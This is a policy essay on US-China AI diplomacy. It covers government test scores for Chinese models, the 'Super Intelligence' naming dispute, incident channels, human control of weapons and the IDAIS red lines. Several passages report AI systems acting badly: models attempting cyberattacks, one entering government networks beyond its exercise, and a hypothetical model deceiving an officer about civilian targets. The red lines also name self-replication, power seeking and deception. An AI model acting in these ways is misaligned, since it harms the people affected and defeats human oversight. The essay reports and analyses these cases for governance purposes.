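CAISI later turned the measure into a "CCP alignment score", the average percentage of Party talking points that a model agrees with when asked a set of questions. In late 2025 CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It scored about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English, and less in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI had added questions since the DeepSeek report, so the two sets of scores are not comparable. NewsGuard, an American company that tracks false news, tested five Chinese models on ten false claims from pro-Beijing sources and found that the models behaved almost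 identically in English and Mandarin. Its results may differ from CAISI's because it tested specific falsehoods, several of them about Taiwan, while CAISI measured agreement with a broader set of talking points.

Trump has also set political requirements for AI at home. In July 2025, on the day the White House published its AI Action Plan, he signed an order on "woke AI" in the federal government. The order requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of a dogma that developers should not build into them. Officials in both countries now judge AI partly by its politics and have to decide which answers are acceptable.

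The American rule is much narrower, though. It governs only what federal agencies buy, so a company can still sell a noncompliant model to other customers. In China, a public service that fails the regulator's review cannot legally launch. The American order also requires neutrality, at least in principle, while the Chinese standard requires agreement with a named set of values. Despite these differences, an American delegate who objects to political content in Chinese safety tests should expect Chinese counterparts to cite both the order and the alignment score.

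### From political content to hacking

CAISI's more recent publications have moved away from political content. In April, CAISI (2026) assessed DeepSeek V4 Pro only on capability and cost, and placed it about eight months behind the leading American models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), from July, covers hacking ability, resistance to hijacking and safeguards against misuse, but doesn't test for Party narratives. A joint British and American assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3 that month dealt only with hacking. But the political mandate remains. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which describes the centre under its new name, still lists "malign foreign influence" from rivals' AI among the subjects it should assess.

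The July reports describe dangers that both governments say they worry about, in enough detail to check. GLM-5.2 refused most requests with an openly malicious purpose. But it refused none of the ten tasks CAISI gave it that involved building a working attack on a software flaw, where CAISI did not say the purpose was malicious. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models, though less often than other Chinese ones. CAISI cautioned that anyone who downloads an open model can remove its safeguards, so these results show only the minimum risk of misuse. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks either. In one of ten attempts, it took over a simulated company network from start to finish.

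*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai announced a stronger model, GLM-5.3, in August 2026 but held back its weights (the files needed to run it independently) because of the hacking risk. The company restricted the most sensitive attack features to vetted security partners, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. There is no evidence that CAISI's report from the month before prompted these steps, and Z.ai has commercial reasons to appear responsible. Still, the 31 risks listed in China's standard do not include this one, so the company went beyond the standard.

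Evaluators in the two countries also use some of the same tools. The results reported at the launch of GLM-5.3 include a score on ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University that CAISI had used on GLM-5.2. CAISI runs many of its tests with Inspect, British software that Shanghai AI Laboratory also uses. Engineers on both sides could therefore run the same hacking tasks and compare scores without first agreeing whether to call the subject safety or security.

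## Summit announcements and the name of the technology

Unlike engineers comparing test scores, diplomats have to name the technology in their texts, and in September 2026 the two governments chose different names.

Before that, both governments had endorsed texts that used a single name for the technology. The Bletchley Declaration of 2023 and the UN General Assembly's two AI resolutions of 2024 all use the term "artificial intelligence". China co-sponsored the American-led resolution in March 2024, and in July the United States co-sponsored a Chinese-led resolution on helping developing countries build up their AI capacity. These texts are good evidence of which words both governments will endorse, but weaker evidence of what the two would accept from each other, because each was joining dozens of other countries.

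The Bletchley signers described frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day, and included narrower systems with similarly harmful abilities. This standard moves whenever models improve, but it depends on what a model can do, so nobody has to decide first whether the model is "generally intelligent" or "superintelligent".

### Two lists from one summit

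The Washington summit ended on 25 September 2026 without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*). Instead, each government published its own list of results. The White House released its list, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late that night, and China's State Council released its own the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes the AI passages of both lists in English. The Chinese wording below comes from a Hong Kong China News Agency (2026) report, *中國外交部：尊重美方“超級智能”提法*.

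| | White House | State Council, in English | Chinese wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" | 中美人工智能对话 (China-US AI dialogue) |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | They agree on its "establishment" | 同意建立 (agree to establish) |
| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" | AI-related risks and benefits |
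| Next meeting | An "exchange" "by November 2026" | An "exchange" "in November 2026" | 下次对话 (the next dialogue), in November |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" | For 人工智能事件 (AI incidents) |

The English sentences match so closely that officials probably worked from a common draft. The phrase "risks and benefits" also avoids the problem of *anquan*, because it uses neither "safety" nor "security". "Risk" (风险) translates easily in both directions.

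The smaller differences matter for judging whether the governments have kept their word. In the White House version, the dialogue already exists, and "next" implies that one exchange had taken place, perhaps the trade teams' talks on AI in New York a few days earlier. Xi likewise told Trump that the two sides could "continue" their AI dialogue. But on 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry when the *first* meeting would be and whether senior officials would attend. Spokesperson Mao Ning suggested asking the responsible department, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* (2026).

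The choice between "exchange" and "dialogue" also affects what would count as a meeting. Two presidents can have an exchange over lunch, whereas the Chinese wording suggests talks between delegations. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) uses the phrase "the next round", which is closer to the Chinese than the State Council's own English wording.

The governments also disagree about where the talks could lead. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). By contrast, Guo Jiakun, China's Foreign Ministry spokesman, spoke on 28 September of a fair system of global AI governance with the UN at its centre, and then of China's readiness to keep talking to Washington, according to Xinhua's Japanese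 service. A promise to "exchange views" is compatible with both positions because it commits neither government to a result.

### What Xi agreed to call it

The White House also announced that the two leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Trump had already said so, according to Webindia123's *Trump says Xi agreed to his "Super Intelligence" rebranding of AI* (2026). The AI items on China's list do not include this agreement.

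On 26 September the Chinese Foreign Ministry published a written answer to a question about the American wording (*外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问*, carried by Beijing News, 2026). The ministry said China "attaches importance to" the American position and "also respects" the American formulation. It added that AI technology was still developing and that the parties could talk further and "seek consensus" in light of the latest situation.

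The ministry's answer reads as a polite refusal. Chinese officials use the word for "formulation", 提法 (*tifa*), for set political phrases, and a government can respect another government's phrase without adopting it. Seeking consensus also implies that there isn't one yet. The ministry used 人工智能 (AI) for the technology throughout its answer, and Qiushi, the Party's theory journal, reprinted the answer on its website. Two days later Guo still spoke of an intergovernmental dialogue on AI.

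But the ministry did not say that the White House was wrong. Xi may have said something polite that Trump took for assent, or may have accepted that the Americans would use the term in their own documents. The published texts do not show which happened, but they do show that by the next day China was not using the name for its own side of the agreement.

In practice, respecting the American phrase meant that each president kept his own word, which is a workable courtesy between governments. In Xinhua's Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), Xi speaks of 人工智能 (*rengong zhineng*, "artificial intelligence") and Trump of 超级智能 (*chaoji zhineng*, "superintelligence").

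In Xinhua's report, Xi asks that the two countries guard against the risks of AI and keep it under human control. In the next paragraph, Trump calls for closer cooperation in "agricultural products, energy, superintelligence" and other fields. Xinhua did not explain that the two men meant the same technology, so a Chinese reader who had missed the September announcements could conclude that Xi was worried about AI while Trump wanted to work with China on something much more powerful.

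### What the new name means in each language

Trump said "Super Intelligence" was a "much more accurate" term because the word "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake", according to IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). His stated reason has little to do with how capable AI has become. On 29 September, four days after the summit, he signed an executive order that told federal agencies to use the new term. The order did not change the legal definition of AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026), so in official American usage the new term also covers ordinary systems such as spam filters.

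Almost everyone else who works on the subject uses the term differently. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the word common, used it for an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every area of interest. The book's Chinese title is 《超级智能》, the same four characters that Xinhua used for Trump's term. English writers can mark the difference with a space and two capital letters, but Chinese writers can't mark it this way because written Chinese has no capitals and puts no spaces between words.

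English-language reports also changed the name. In covering Bessent's 10 November remarks on the dialogue, *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) called its subject "superintelligence", in lower case, but explained that this was the administration's preferred term. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, inserted "[superintelligence]" after Bessent's "SI" without explaining that he meant AI. Sputnik's Chinese service translated the same "SI" as 人工智能 ("artificial intelligence"), which conveyed his meaning but dropped his term.

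The mismatch could damage an agreement. Suppose the two governments promise to report "SI incidents". On the American definition, they would have to report failures in any AI system, even a hospital scheduling program. On Bostrom's technical definition, the promise would cover only systems far beyond human ability, so a government could keep silent about a serious accident because the model was not superintelligent. A promise not to release superintelligence without proof of safety would limit only future systems on Bostrom's definition, but it would apply to every chatbot on the American one.

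The name also makes safety discussions harder. Some researchers worry specifically about AI far beyond human ability, which may be harder to control than today's models. American officials who want to raise that danger with Beijing now need another word for such AI, because their government uses the usual one for the whole field.

The name could also encourage racing. A Chinese planner who reads that Washington wants talks on "superintelligence" might infer that the Americans expect to build it soon. The inference would be understandable, since Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that Trump has described beating China as the main thing that matters in the AI race. But there is no sign that Beijing drew it, and the ministry's mild answer suggests that Chinese officials treated the name as an American preference they could tolerate.

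A one-sentence definition would remove most of these problems, and American law already provides one. Negotiators could also keep the name in the title of the talks and use a plainer word in the text. Bessent used one when he spoke of testing "advanced models". Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, writing in the collection by Xiao and colleagues, likewise lists "loss of control over advanced AI systems" among the risks both countries share. "Advanced" still needs a threshold, but it has the same meaning in both languages and does not imply who will be first.

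### "General AI" in Chinese

The term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) raises a similar difficulty. English speakers usually mean a system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. OpenAI's charter, for example, defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The standard Chinese translation is 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*), and *tongyong* means "general-purpose" or "in general use".

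Chinese translators use 通用人工智能, the term for artificial general intelligence (AGI), for "general-purpose AI" in the European Union's AI Act as well, a category that includes models already on sale. A Chinese sentence about 通用人工智能 may therefore refer to a future machine that rivals humans or to the chatbots people use now. In April 2023, the official summary of a Politburo meeting called for attention to developing 通用人工智能 and preventing its risks. This can be translated into English as a decision by China's leaders to pursue AGI, but it can also mean that, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, they wanted China to have its own large models.

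Some Chinese writers clearly mean the stronger idea. In the same Tsinghua collection, Lu Chuanying defines AGI as a system that can learn, reason and adapt across domains, in contrast to "narrow" AI built for particular tasks. Lu's definition does not mention human performance. Two experts could therefore both say "AGI", translate it correctly, and still disagree about whether a given model had reached it.

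Lu also expects AGI to change the distribution of power between countries and calls it an issue of "paramount strategic importance". Lu argues that most discussion of AGI assumes technology and industry will drive its development while the state supports or regulates. Lu finds this assumption increasingly inadequate given the unclear technical path, the enormous investment and the wide effects on society. Lu is arguing about the role of the state, not calling for a race, but still ties AGI to national power, as American race language does. Using the term in a joint text would therefore raise the issue of strategic advantage even if both sides agreed on a definition.

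In that collection, Sun suggests that China and the United States start from risks that cross borders, and think of themselves as "co-risk bearers" as well as technological competitors. This approach is easier to use because officials can discuss a model's faults without first deciding whether it is AGI.

### What counts as an incident

"Incident" is the most useful word in the two lists because a government can use it before it knows what has happened. The sender would have to establish the cause first if the channel were only for "accidents", and would have to begin by accusing someone or admitting responsibility if it were for "attacks".

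Much like the English "incident", the Chinese word 事件 (*shijian*) is distinct from 事故 (accident) and 攻击 (attack) and implies no blame. It can be broader than the English word, since Chinese officials also call protests "mass incidents" (群体性事件). A Chinese official might want to report an AI-generated rumour that brought crowds onto the streets, while an American official would probably regard the same rumour as a matter of free speech.

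The term was also acceptable to Chinese specialists before the summit. In June 2026 Xiao had proposed stronger communication channels for "major AI incidents". Berkowitz reports that some of the press preferred to compare the new channel to the Cold War "red telephone". That comparison makes the channel's purpose easy to grasp, but it fits a software fault poorly because it suggests two enemies trying to avoid a nuclear war.

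Even with a neutral word, the policy must specify how serious an incident has to be to qualify, and American officials have described several thresholds. The White House list covers "SI incidents" of any size, while Bessent spoke of "serious" ones. According to Stan, the US had proposed before the summit that alerts cover incidents that count as national security threats. This last threshold would exclude trivial faults, but it would also revive the argument over what national security covers, which Xi had raised in July.

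EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) describes a further limit in Bessent's speech, that each government would report incidents involving its own models. This is clear enough when a company runs a model on its own servers, but much less clear for open models. If a criminal in a third country downloads a Chinese model, alters it and attacks an American hospital, the Chinese government may not know about the attack and may reasonably say that the model is no longer Chinese.

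Whether an incident must be reported depends on how the threshold is defined. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached records tied to individual patients. The incident might not be serious enough to report under a rule about harm done, but it would qualify under a rule about AI systems entering government networks. Under either rule, Washington and Beijing would still have to decide whether to tell each other about events in other countries.

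As of 17 November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, what would qualify for an alert or what either side should do after receiving one, according to EconoTimes. Berkowitz had found in September that the form of the notifications was also unclear. The failed call over the Chinese balloon in 2023 showed that staffing matters. An engineer on duty could ask useful questions about a runaway agent, while a diplomat might have to wait for instructions.

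EconoTimes also cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the two countries lack shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, suggested starting with limited exchanges of nonsensitive technical information, though he thought distrust could hinder even this.

The best trigger would be something officials can observe within hours. For instance, each government could agree to send a message when an AI agent operating from its territory has entered a government or infrastructure network in the other country. The first message would state when this began, which systems were affected and whether anyone had stopped the agent, and an explanation of the cause could follow. This avoids the word "unintended", so nobody has to prove good intentions before giving a warning.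 The channel can do little about a break-in that a government ordered, because that government would not report it.

### Whether the November dialogue took place

There is no clear public evidence that the dialogue held a separate session. On 10 November, Bessent said that the Shenzhen meeting would "advance" the dialogue. A week later, EconoTimes reported that the governments had not announced a separate date. Xinhua's Chinese account of 19 November says the presidents agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole, but does not mention a session of the dialogue or the incident channel. By early December, neither government appears to have announced that a separate session had taken place.

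Officials may have met without announcing it. Vice-Premier He Lifeng, Bessent's counterpart in the New York talks, attended the presidents' meeting, and Bessent had planned to travel to China that week. IANS had also suggested in September that the "next exchange" was the Shenzhen summit itself. If it was, the White House could say it kept its promise, because Trump and Xi did exchange views on AI that month. Beijing would find it harder to count that conversation as the "dialogue" in its Chinese list.

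## Human control over weapons and over AI

After the Shenzhen meeting, both governments spoke of human control. Diplomats had already argued over that phrase for more than a decade in UN talks on weapons that choose their own targets. China and the United States had to describe in those talks which weapons they would accept, so the record is a better guide to what each means by human control than the presidents' remarks.

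### "Meaningful human control" in the UN talks

The British campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. The word "meaningful" excludes nominal control, such as that of a soldier who presses a button every time a light turns green. Gerald Mako's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (Lieber Institute, 2026) defines the phrase as a requirement that people keep sufficient oversight, judgment and accountability over a weapon's critical functions, particularly the choice of targets and the attack itself. This definition leaves open how much oversight is sufficient, which governments have argued about since the phrase was introduced.

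The talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts or bans weapons such as blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so a single government can block a text. International forums have no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon, according to the US Congressional Research Service (2026). A Group of Governmental Experts, the GGE on LAWS, has drafted a provisional definition in its *Rolling text* (2025), which describes a weapon that can identify, select and attack a target without human intervention.

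The draft no longer includes the word "meaningful". ThePrint reported that by March 2026 it proposed "context appropriate human judgment and control". In September the chair suggested reversing the order to "control and human judgment". Some civil-society groups had noticed the trend, and UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists a side event that week with a title ending in "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'".

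In the new word order, "human" no longer describes the control. In the automatic transcript published as the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Israel's delegate welcomed the change because people could easily read the old phrase as meaning ongoing human control over a weapon in operation. The British delegate argued that control by individual people is only one of the many ways states control their forces. Portugal had said that control must be inherently human. The chair's text did add that human beings exercise the control "directly or indirectly". This was enough for Greece, but Bangladesh worried that human involvement could become merely remote or procedural.

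Singapore objected on more practical grounds to Ireland's proposal that people should keep the ability to act on their judgment throughout a weapon's operation. Its delegate said that an air-defence system may have only seconds to stop an incoming attack, so nobody could intervene meaningfully.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, offered a way around this. In its view, the law requires people to control a weapon's *effects* in a particular attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. They can do this beforehand by limiting the kind of target, the area, the duration and the scale of the operation. This defines "human control" in terms that lawyers and engineers can use. But the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) also identifies two serious gaps in the draft. The draft does not prohibit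 autonomous weapons that target people, and it no longer restricts autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars.

The draft had majority support, but the United States and Russia proposed late changes and deletions, according to Le Poidevin's *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (2026). Diplomats told her that the US position had hardened over six months and that Washington wanted something closer to guidelines than a treaty. The experts produced a final report, but ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that the treaty's review conference in November agreed only to more talks, with no firm commitment to limit the weapons.

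### Why Washington prefers "judgment"

The Pentagon's rule on these weapons, Directive 3000.09, dates from November 2012. As of March 2026, its latest version was from January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service. It requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", according to a Department of Defense summary. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for copying this clause from the 2012 version without clarifying it.

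Judgment and control can happen at different times. A commander exercises judgment before launch, by deciding what to attack, where and with which weapon. "Control" suggests that somebody can still intervene after launch, which is impossible with many ordinary weapons, such as artillery shells. An article in War on the Rocks, an American defence website, similarly argues that the related phrase "human in the loop" falsely implies continuous oversight. It recommends emphasising the person who authorises force before a weapon is deployed. The article also objects to the phrase on military grounds, because American forces are preparing for a possible war in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications, and a weapon that has to wait for permission is useless if the request cannot get through.

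"Appropriate" is vague on purpose. In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, the US government called the term flexible because no fixed level of human judgment suits every situation.

The American argument works well for an artillery shell, which lands within minutes of the decision to fire. It works less well for a weapon that searches an area for hours, because the facts may change after launch. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and returns to civilian use before the strike. The commander's judgment was sound at launch, but the weapon would now kill civilian passengers.

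The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* does not prohibit any type of autonomous weapon, as War on the Rocks points out. It also does not cover cyber capabilities, so its clause on human judgment would not apply to an AI agent that broke into a power grid for the US military, even though such agents worry both the US and Chinese governments.

### China's five criteria

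China supports a treaty on autonomous weapons, but only "when conditions are ripe", meaning after governments agree on definitions and scope. When 156 states backed a UN resolution in November 2025 to speed up the work, China abstained and the United States and Russia voted against it, according to the Lieber Institute.

China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) divides the weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which states should ban, and "acceptable" ones, which they should regulate. An unacceptable weapon has five features:

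1. **Lethality:** it carries enough of a charge to kill.
2. **Autonomy:** no human intervenes or has control during the entire task.
3. **Impossibility of termination:** nobody can stop it once it has started.
4. **Indiscriminate killing:** it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
5. **Evolution:** it learns on its own and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

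China proposes banning only weapons with all five features. Its list is open-ended ("include but not limited to"), so negotiators could add a sixth feature, which would narrow the ban further.

Few armies would want such a weapon, and the law of war already forbids indiscriminate attacks. Lawfare, an American website on law and security, argued that a ban on these terms could be symbolic and implicitly legitimise the development of other autonomous weapons. The Lieber Institute's article adds that China is developing many of the weapons its definition leaves out. One defence of the proposal is that states find it easiest to ban weapons they don't need. China's model is the treaty's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers. Even a narrow ban would establish that some autonomous weapons are unacceptable.

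In the paper, China says acceptable weapons may be highly autonomous "but are always under human control". By this, it means that people can use them in a secure, reliable and manageable way and suspend them at any time, and that the weapons comply with the law of war.

### One weapon under both definitions

A loitering munition is a small drone with a warhead that circles while it looks for a target. Several armies already use such weapons. In a hypothetical case, a commander sets one to attack air-defence radars within an area of 400 square kilometres for up to two hours. The enemy is jamming its radio link, so nobody can call it back. The munition, which does not learn in flight, finds a radar by itself and dives into it.

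| Text | Is the drone covered? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| US directive | Yes, it selects and attacks targets without further action by an operator | Senior officials must normally approve it before development and again before use |
| China's proposed ban | No, it attacks only radars and does not evolve | No ban |
| China's "acceptable" class | Not while the link is jammed, because nobody can suspend it | Unclear |
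| UN draft of September 2026 | Yes, people chose the type of target but the drone chose the radar | Lawful use depends on limits such as area and time |

The Pentagon could count the commander's choice of area, time and target as an appropriate level of judgment. China's proposal is harder to apply because the drone fits neither of its classes. The drone has at most three of the five features, too few for the ban, but people can't suspend it at any time, as the proposal requires of an acceptable weapon. On this point China's wording is stricter than the American clause, which does not require that people always be able to stop a weapon. If Chinese negotiators mean it literally, they would have to accept limits on drones that work under jamming.

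The UN row follows the chair's explanation on the last day of the September talks. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair said that the draft covers a weapon if it selects on its own which objects within a category to attack. Coverage depends on what the weapon can do, regardless of what its designers built it for.

If the drone searched for enemy soldiers instead, the US directive would still allow it after review, and China's ban would not apply as long as the drone could tell soldiers from civilians. But the ICRC's proposed additions would forbid it.

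The directive is the only one of these texts that is binding, and it applies only to the American military. China's paper is a proposal to other governments, and Beijing discloses very little about how it reviews its new weapons. The law of war applies to both countries, but it places duties on people and states without specifying how much a machine may decide.

### The nuclear statement of November 2024

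Biden and Xi applied the idea to the use of nuclear weapons when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024. The White House readout recorded their agreement to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's official summary recorded the same agreement, using the phrase 由人类控制 ("controlled by humans"). The United States, Britain and France had already made this commitment, and in May 2024 an American official had publicly urged China and Russia to do the same.

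Here the two readouts agree on substance, unlike the American and Chinese accounts of Shenzhen. They differ mainly in emphasis, since China's gives much more space to Taiwan and the general state of relations. The White House readout also refers to developing military AI in a "prudent and responsible manner". China had used those words about military AI in its 2022 weapons paper, so they probably came from the Chinese side. If so, American officials accepted Chinese wording on a military subject without any public difficulty.

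The Lima statement covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the information behind it. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. If an AI system had analysed the data and reported an attack with 99% certainty, a human would still have controlled the decision, as the statement requires, but Petrov would have had less reason to doubt the warning. The Biden administration's 2022 nuclear policy went further than the Lima statement by promising a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

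The leaders also did not mention AI in conventional weapons or cyberattacks that could disable nuclear forces, either of which might push a government to use its nuclear weapons early. They did not agree on a way to check compliance either. Inspectors can count missiles, but they would have to see secret command software to know what it does, and engineers could change it after the inspectors left.

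These omissions made the statement easier to agree on. Neither government had to give up a weapon or reveal anything, and letting a machine decide whether to launch nuclear weapons would frighten a country's own leaders as much as the enemy's. The statement is still clearer than most official language on AI, because it identifies an act and requires a human to decide on it.

### From weapons to AI as a whole

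China had already applied the phrase to AI in general in its 2023 governance initiative and at the Shanghai conference in July 2026. In September, Xi said at the White House that the two countries should "ensure the development of AI is always under human control", according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). In Shenzhen on 19 November, he called for both countries to ensure that AI itself is 始终处于人类控制之下, "always under human control". The two remarks differ in what people should control. A government can control the *development* of AI with laws and licences, but control of AI itself also depends on whether a system obeys its operators. This difference may be due only to translation, because the September remark comes from an English report.

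The next day Bessent told the American broadcaster CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", AsiaOne reported. No written statement from the talks contains this agreement, and Xinhua's account of the meeting does not mention military decisions. The presidents may have made an oral agreement that Beijing chose not to publish, or Xi may have used his general phrase, which the Americans took to cover weapons. In either case, Bessent's remark is evidence only of what Washington wants the phrase to mean.

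Bessent also described the agreement in two ways. His first phrase, "any military decisions", would include the choice of each target and perhaps of a supply route. Later in the interview he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A general who orders an offensive would satisfy this second version, even if thousands of drones then chose their own targets. The second version adds little to what the Pentagon's directive already requires, whereas the first would go well beyond it. Both versions require only that a human be "involved", which is weaker than requiring that a human be in control.

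### Three kinds of control

Chinese and American speakers have used "human control" for at least three requirements:

| Meaning | Question to ask | Closest use |
|---|---|---|
| A person in the decision | Did someone with authority decide on this act? | The Lima statement and Bessent's remarks |
| State command | Does the system serve a government's purposes under its rules? | Possibly Xi's September remark |
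| Control of a system that resists correction | Can people stop it even when it acts against them? | Possibly Xi's November remark |

A system can meet one requirement and fail another. An officer might approve every target on a list, while the model that wrote the list hides evidence that some are civilian. The officer makes each decision, but nobody can correct the model because nobody knows it is deceiving them. Conversely, an obedient AI could run an air campaign by itself but stop whenever a general told it to. A criminal who uses a compliant model to attack a hospital has full control over a system that the state does not control at all.

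China's weapons paper mixes these meanings. Its condition that people can suspend a weapon at any time is about control of the system, as is its warning about machines that learn beyond human expectations. Its call for each country to choose its own rules for acceptable weapons is closer to state command. The British argument about how states control their forces is also closer to state command, so this reading is not unique to China.

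Xi's word for "human", 人类, refers to humankind. "Under human control" in English can mean that a particular person is in charge, but the Chinese phrase, 处于人类控制之下, is closer to "under the control of humankind". A government that claims to act for its people could say it meets that standard without putting any particular person in charge of a decision. This is one reason not to treat Bessent's "a human being" as a translation of Xi's phrase.

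It is unclear whether Xi had the third meaning in mind. In July he warned of loss of control over AI, which suggests at least some concern about systems that do not obey. But in Shenzhen he gave no example, and someone worried about private companies could have used the same sentence.

### Does the vagueness help?

A vague phrase can be useful because it keeps governments talking until they can be more precise. In the September talks, Greece, Canada and Panama preferred the old order of the words but were willing to accept the new one, because either left room for their views. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye was ready to join a consensus after stating that "control and human judgment" set no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control. A sharper definition would probably have lost Türkiye's support. Vague words can also become more specific over time.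 The draft came to include limits on targets, area and duration, and Panama's delegate said that human control was no longer a vague idea after ten years of discussion. The Lima statement might never have appeared if officials had first had to define AI or decide which parts of a nuclear command system it covered.

The argument against a phrase everyone can accept is that it may not require any government to change. The Pentagon can say that it already ensures appropriate judgment, and China can say that its weapons are acceptable because none has all five features. Türkiye said it supported the wording on the understanding that it added nothing to existing law. The phrase can also do harm if a government uses its support for human control to make a new weapon look responsible. The disagreement returned whenever diplomats tried to be specific, so they spent part of the final week on word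 order.

The evidence favours the critics where the phrase covers AI as a whole. "AI should always be under human control" has not required either government to give anything up, and neither has said which systems would violate it. In the weapons talks, the vague wording did give the experts time to write practical limits, though the November conference made none of them binding. The phrase has worked best in the Lima statement, where it applies only to the decision to use nuclear weapons.

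"Human control" has an advantage over most other terms because it does not present AI as something to be won. Bessent said the agreement he described had "nothing to do with competition", and the term is consistent with that. The term could still lead to suspicion in a war, since a country that keeps people involved in every decision may fear that its rival is faster.

Negotiators could keep the phrase "human control" and attach it to another specific act. For example, both governments could promise that an officer will compare any AI-generated missile warning with data from a separate sensor before it reaches a national leader. Neither could fully verify the other's compliance, but each could describe its procedure and practise it in exercises. The promise would also extend the Lima statement to the information a leader uses to decide.

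## Red lines

A red line is a limit, stated in advance, that an AI system, a developer or a state must not cross. Like the Lima statement on nuclear weapons, it applies to something specific. Chinese and Western experts have jointly signed several lists of such limits.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Experts drew up the best-known list of red lines at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of private meetings that began in October 2023. Four computer scientists started the series: Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) lists five meetings so far, near Oxford and in Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London.

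In Beijing in March 2024, 24 people signed a statement on red lines, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #13*. They included Yao, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, all winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice-minister of foreign affairs, and some British officials also signed. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) has five lines:

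| Red line | What the signers ruled out | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Replication or improvement | AI that can copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help | How specific the approval must be |
| Power seeking | AI that acts to "unduly increase its power and influence" | What counts as undue |
| Weapons | AI that substantially helps people design weapons of mass destruction, or violates the treaties on biological and chemical weapons | How much help is substantial |
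| Cyberattacks | AI that can carry out seriously harmful attacks on its own | How large a loss is serious |
| Deception | AI that can consistently mislead its designers or regulators about the other four | How often is "consistently" |

The red lines on copying, cyberattacks and deception forbid the ability to do these things, so a model could cross them without ever having done any of the three. None of the five red lines mentions a country, and a Chinese or American official could repeat them without accusing the other side. The World Economic Forum (2025) has since used similar examples, including unauthorised self-replication and breaking into computer systems.

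To enforce the red lines, the signers wanted each country to register its largest models and training runs. Access to global markets would depend on an international audit of whether a country's rules met a shared standard. A Chinese official who has watched Washington restrict chip exports might see this condition as another way to shut Chinese companies out.

The Venice meeting in September 2024 focused on enforcing the Beijing lines, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) added early-warning thresholds, levels of ability at which a model may be getting close to a red line. Models below these thresholds would need only limited testing. Developers of models above them would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative analysis meant to convince scientists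 that the system is safe, and governments could require independent experts to approve it before further training or release. The statement also called for research into ways for one state to check another's claims.

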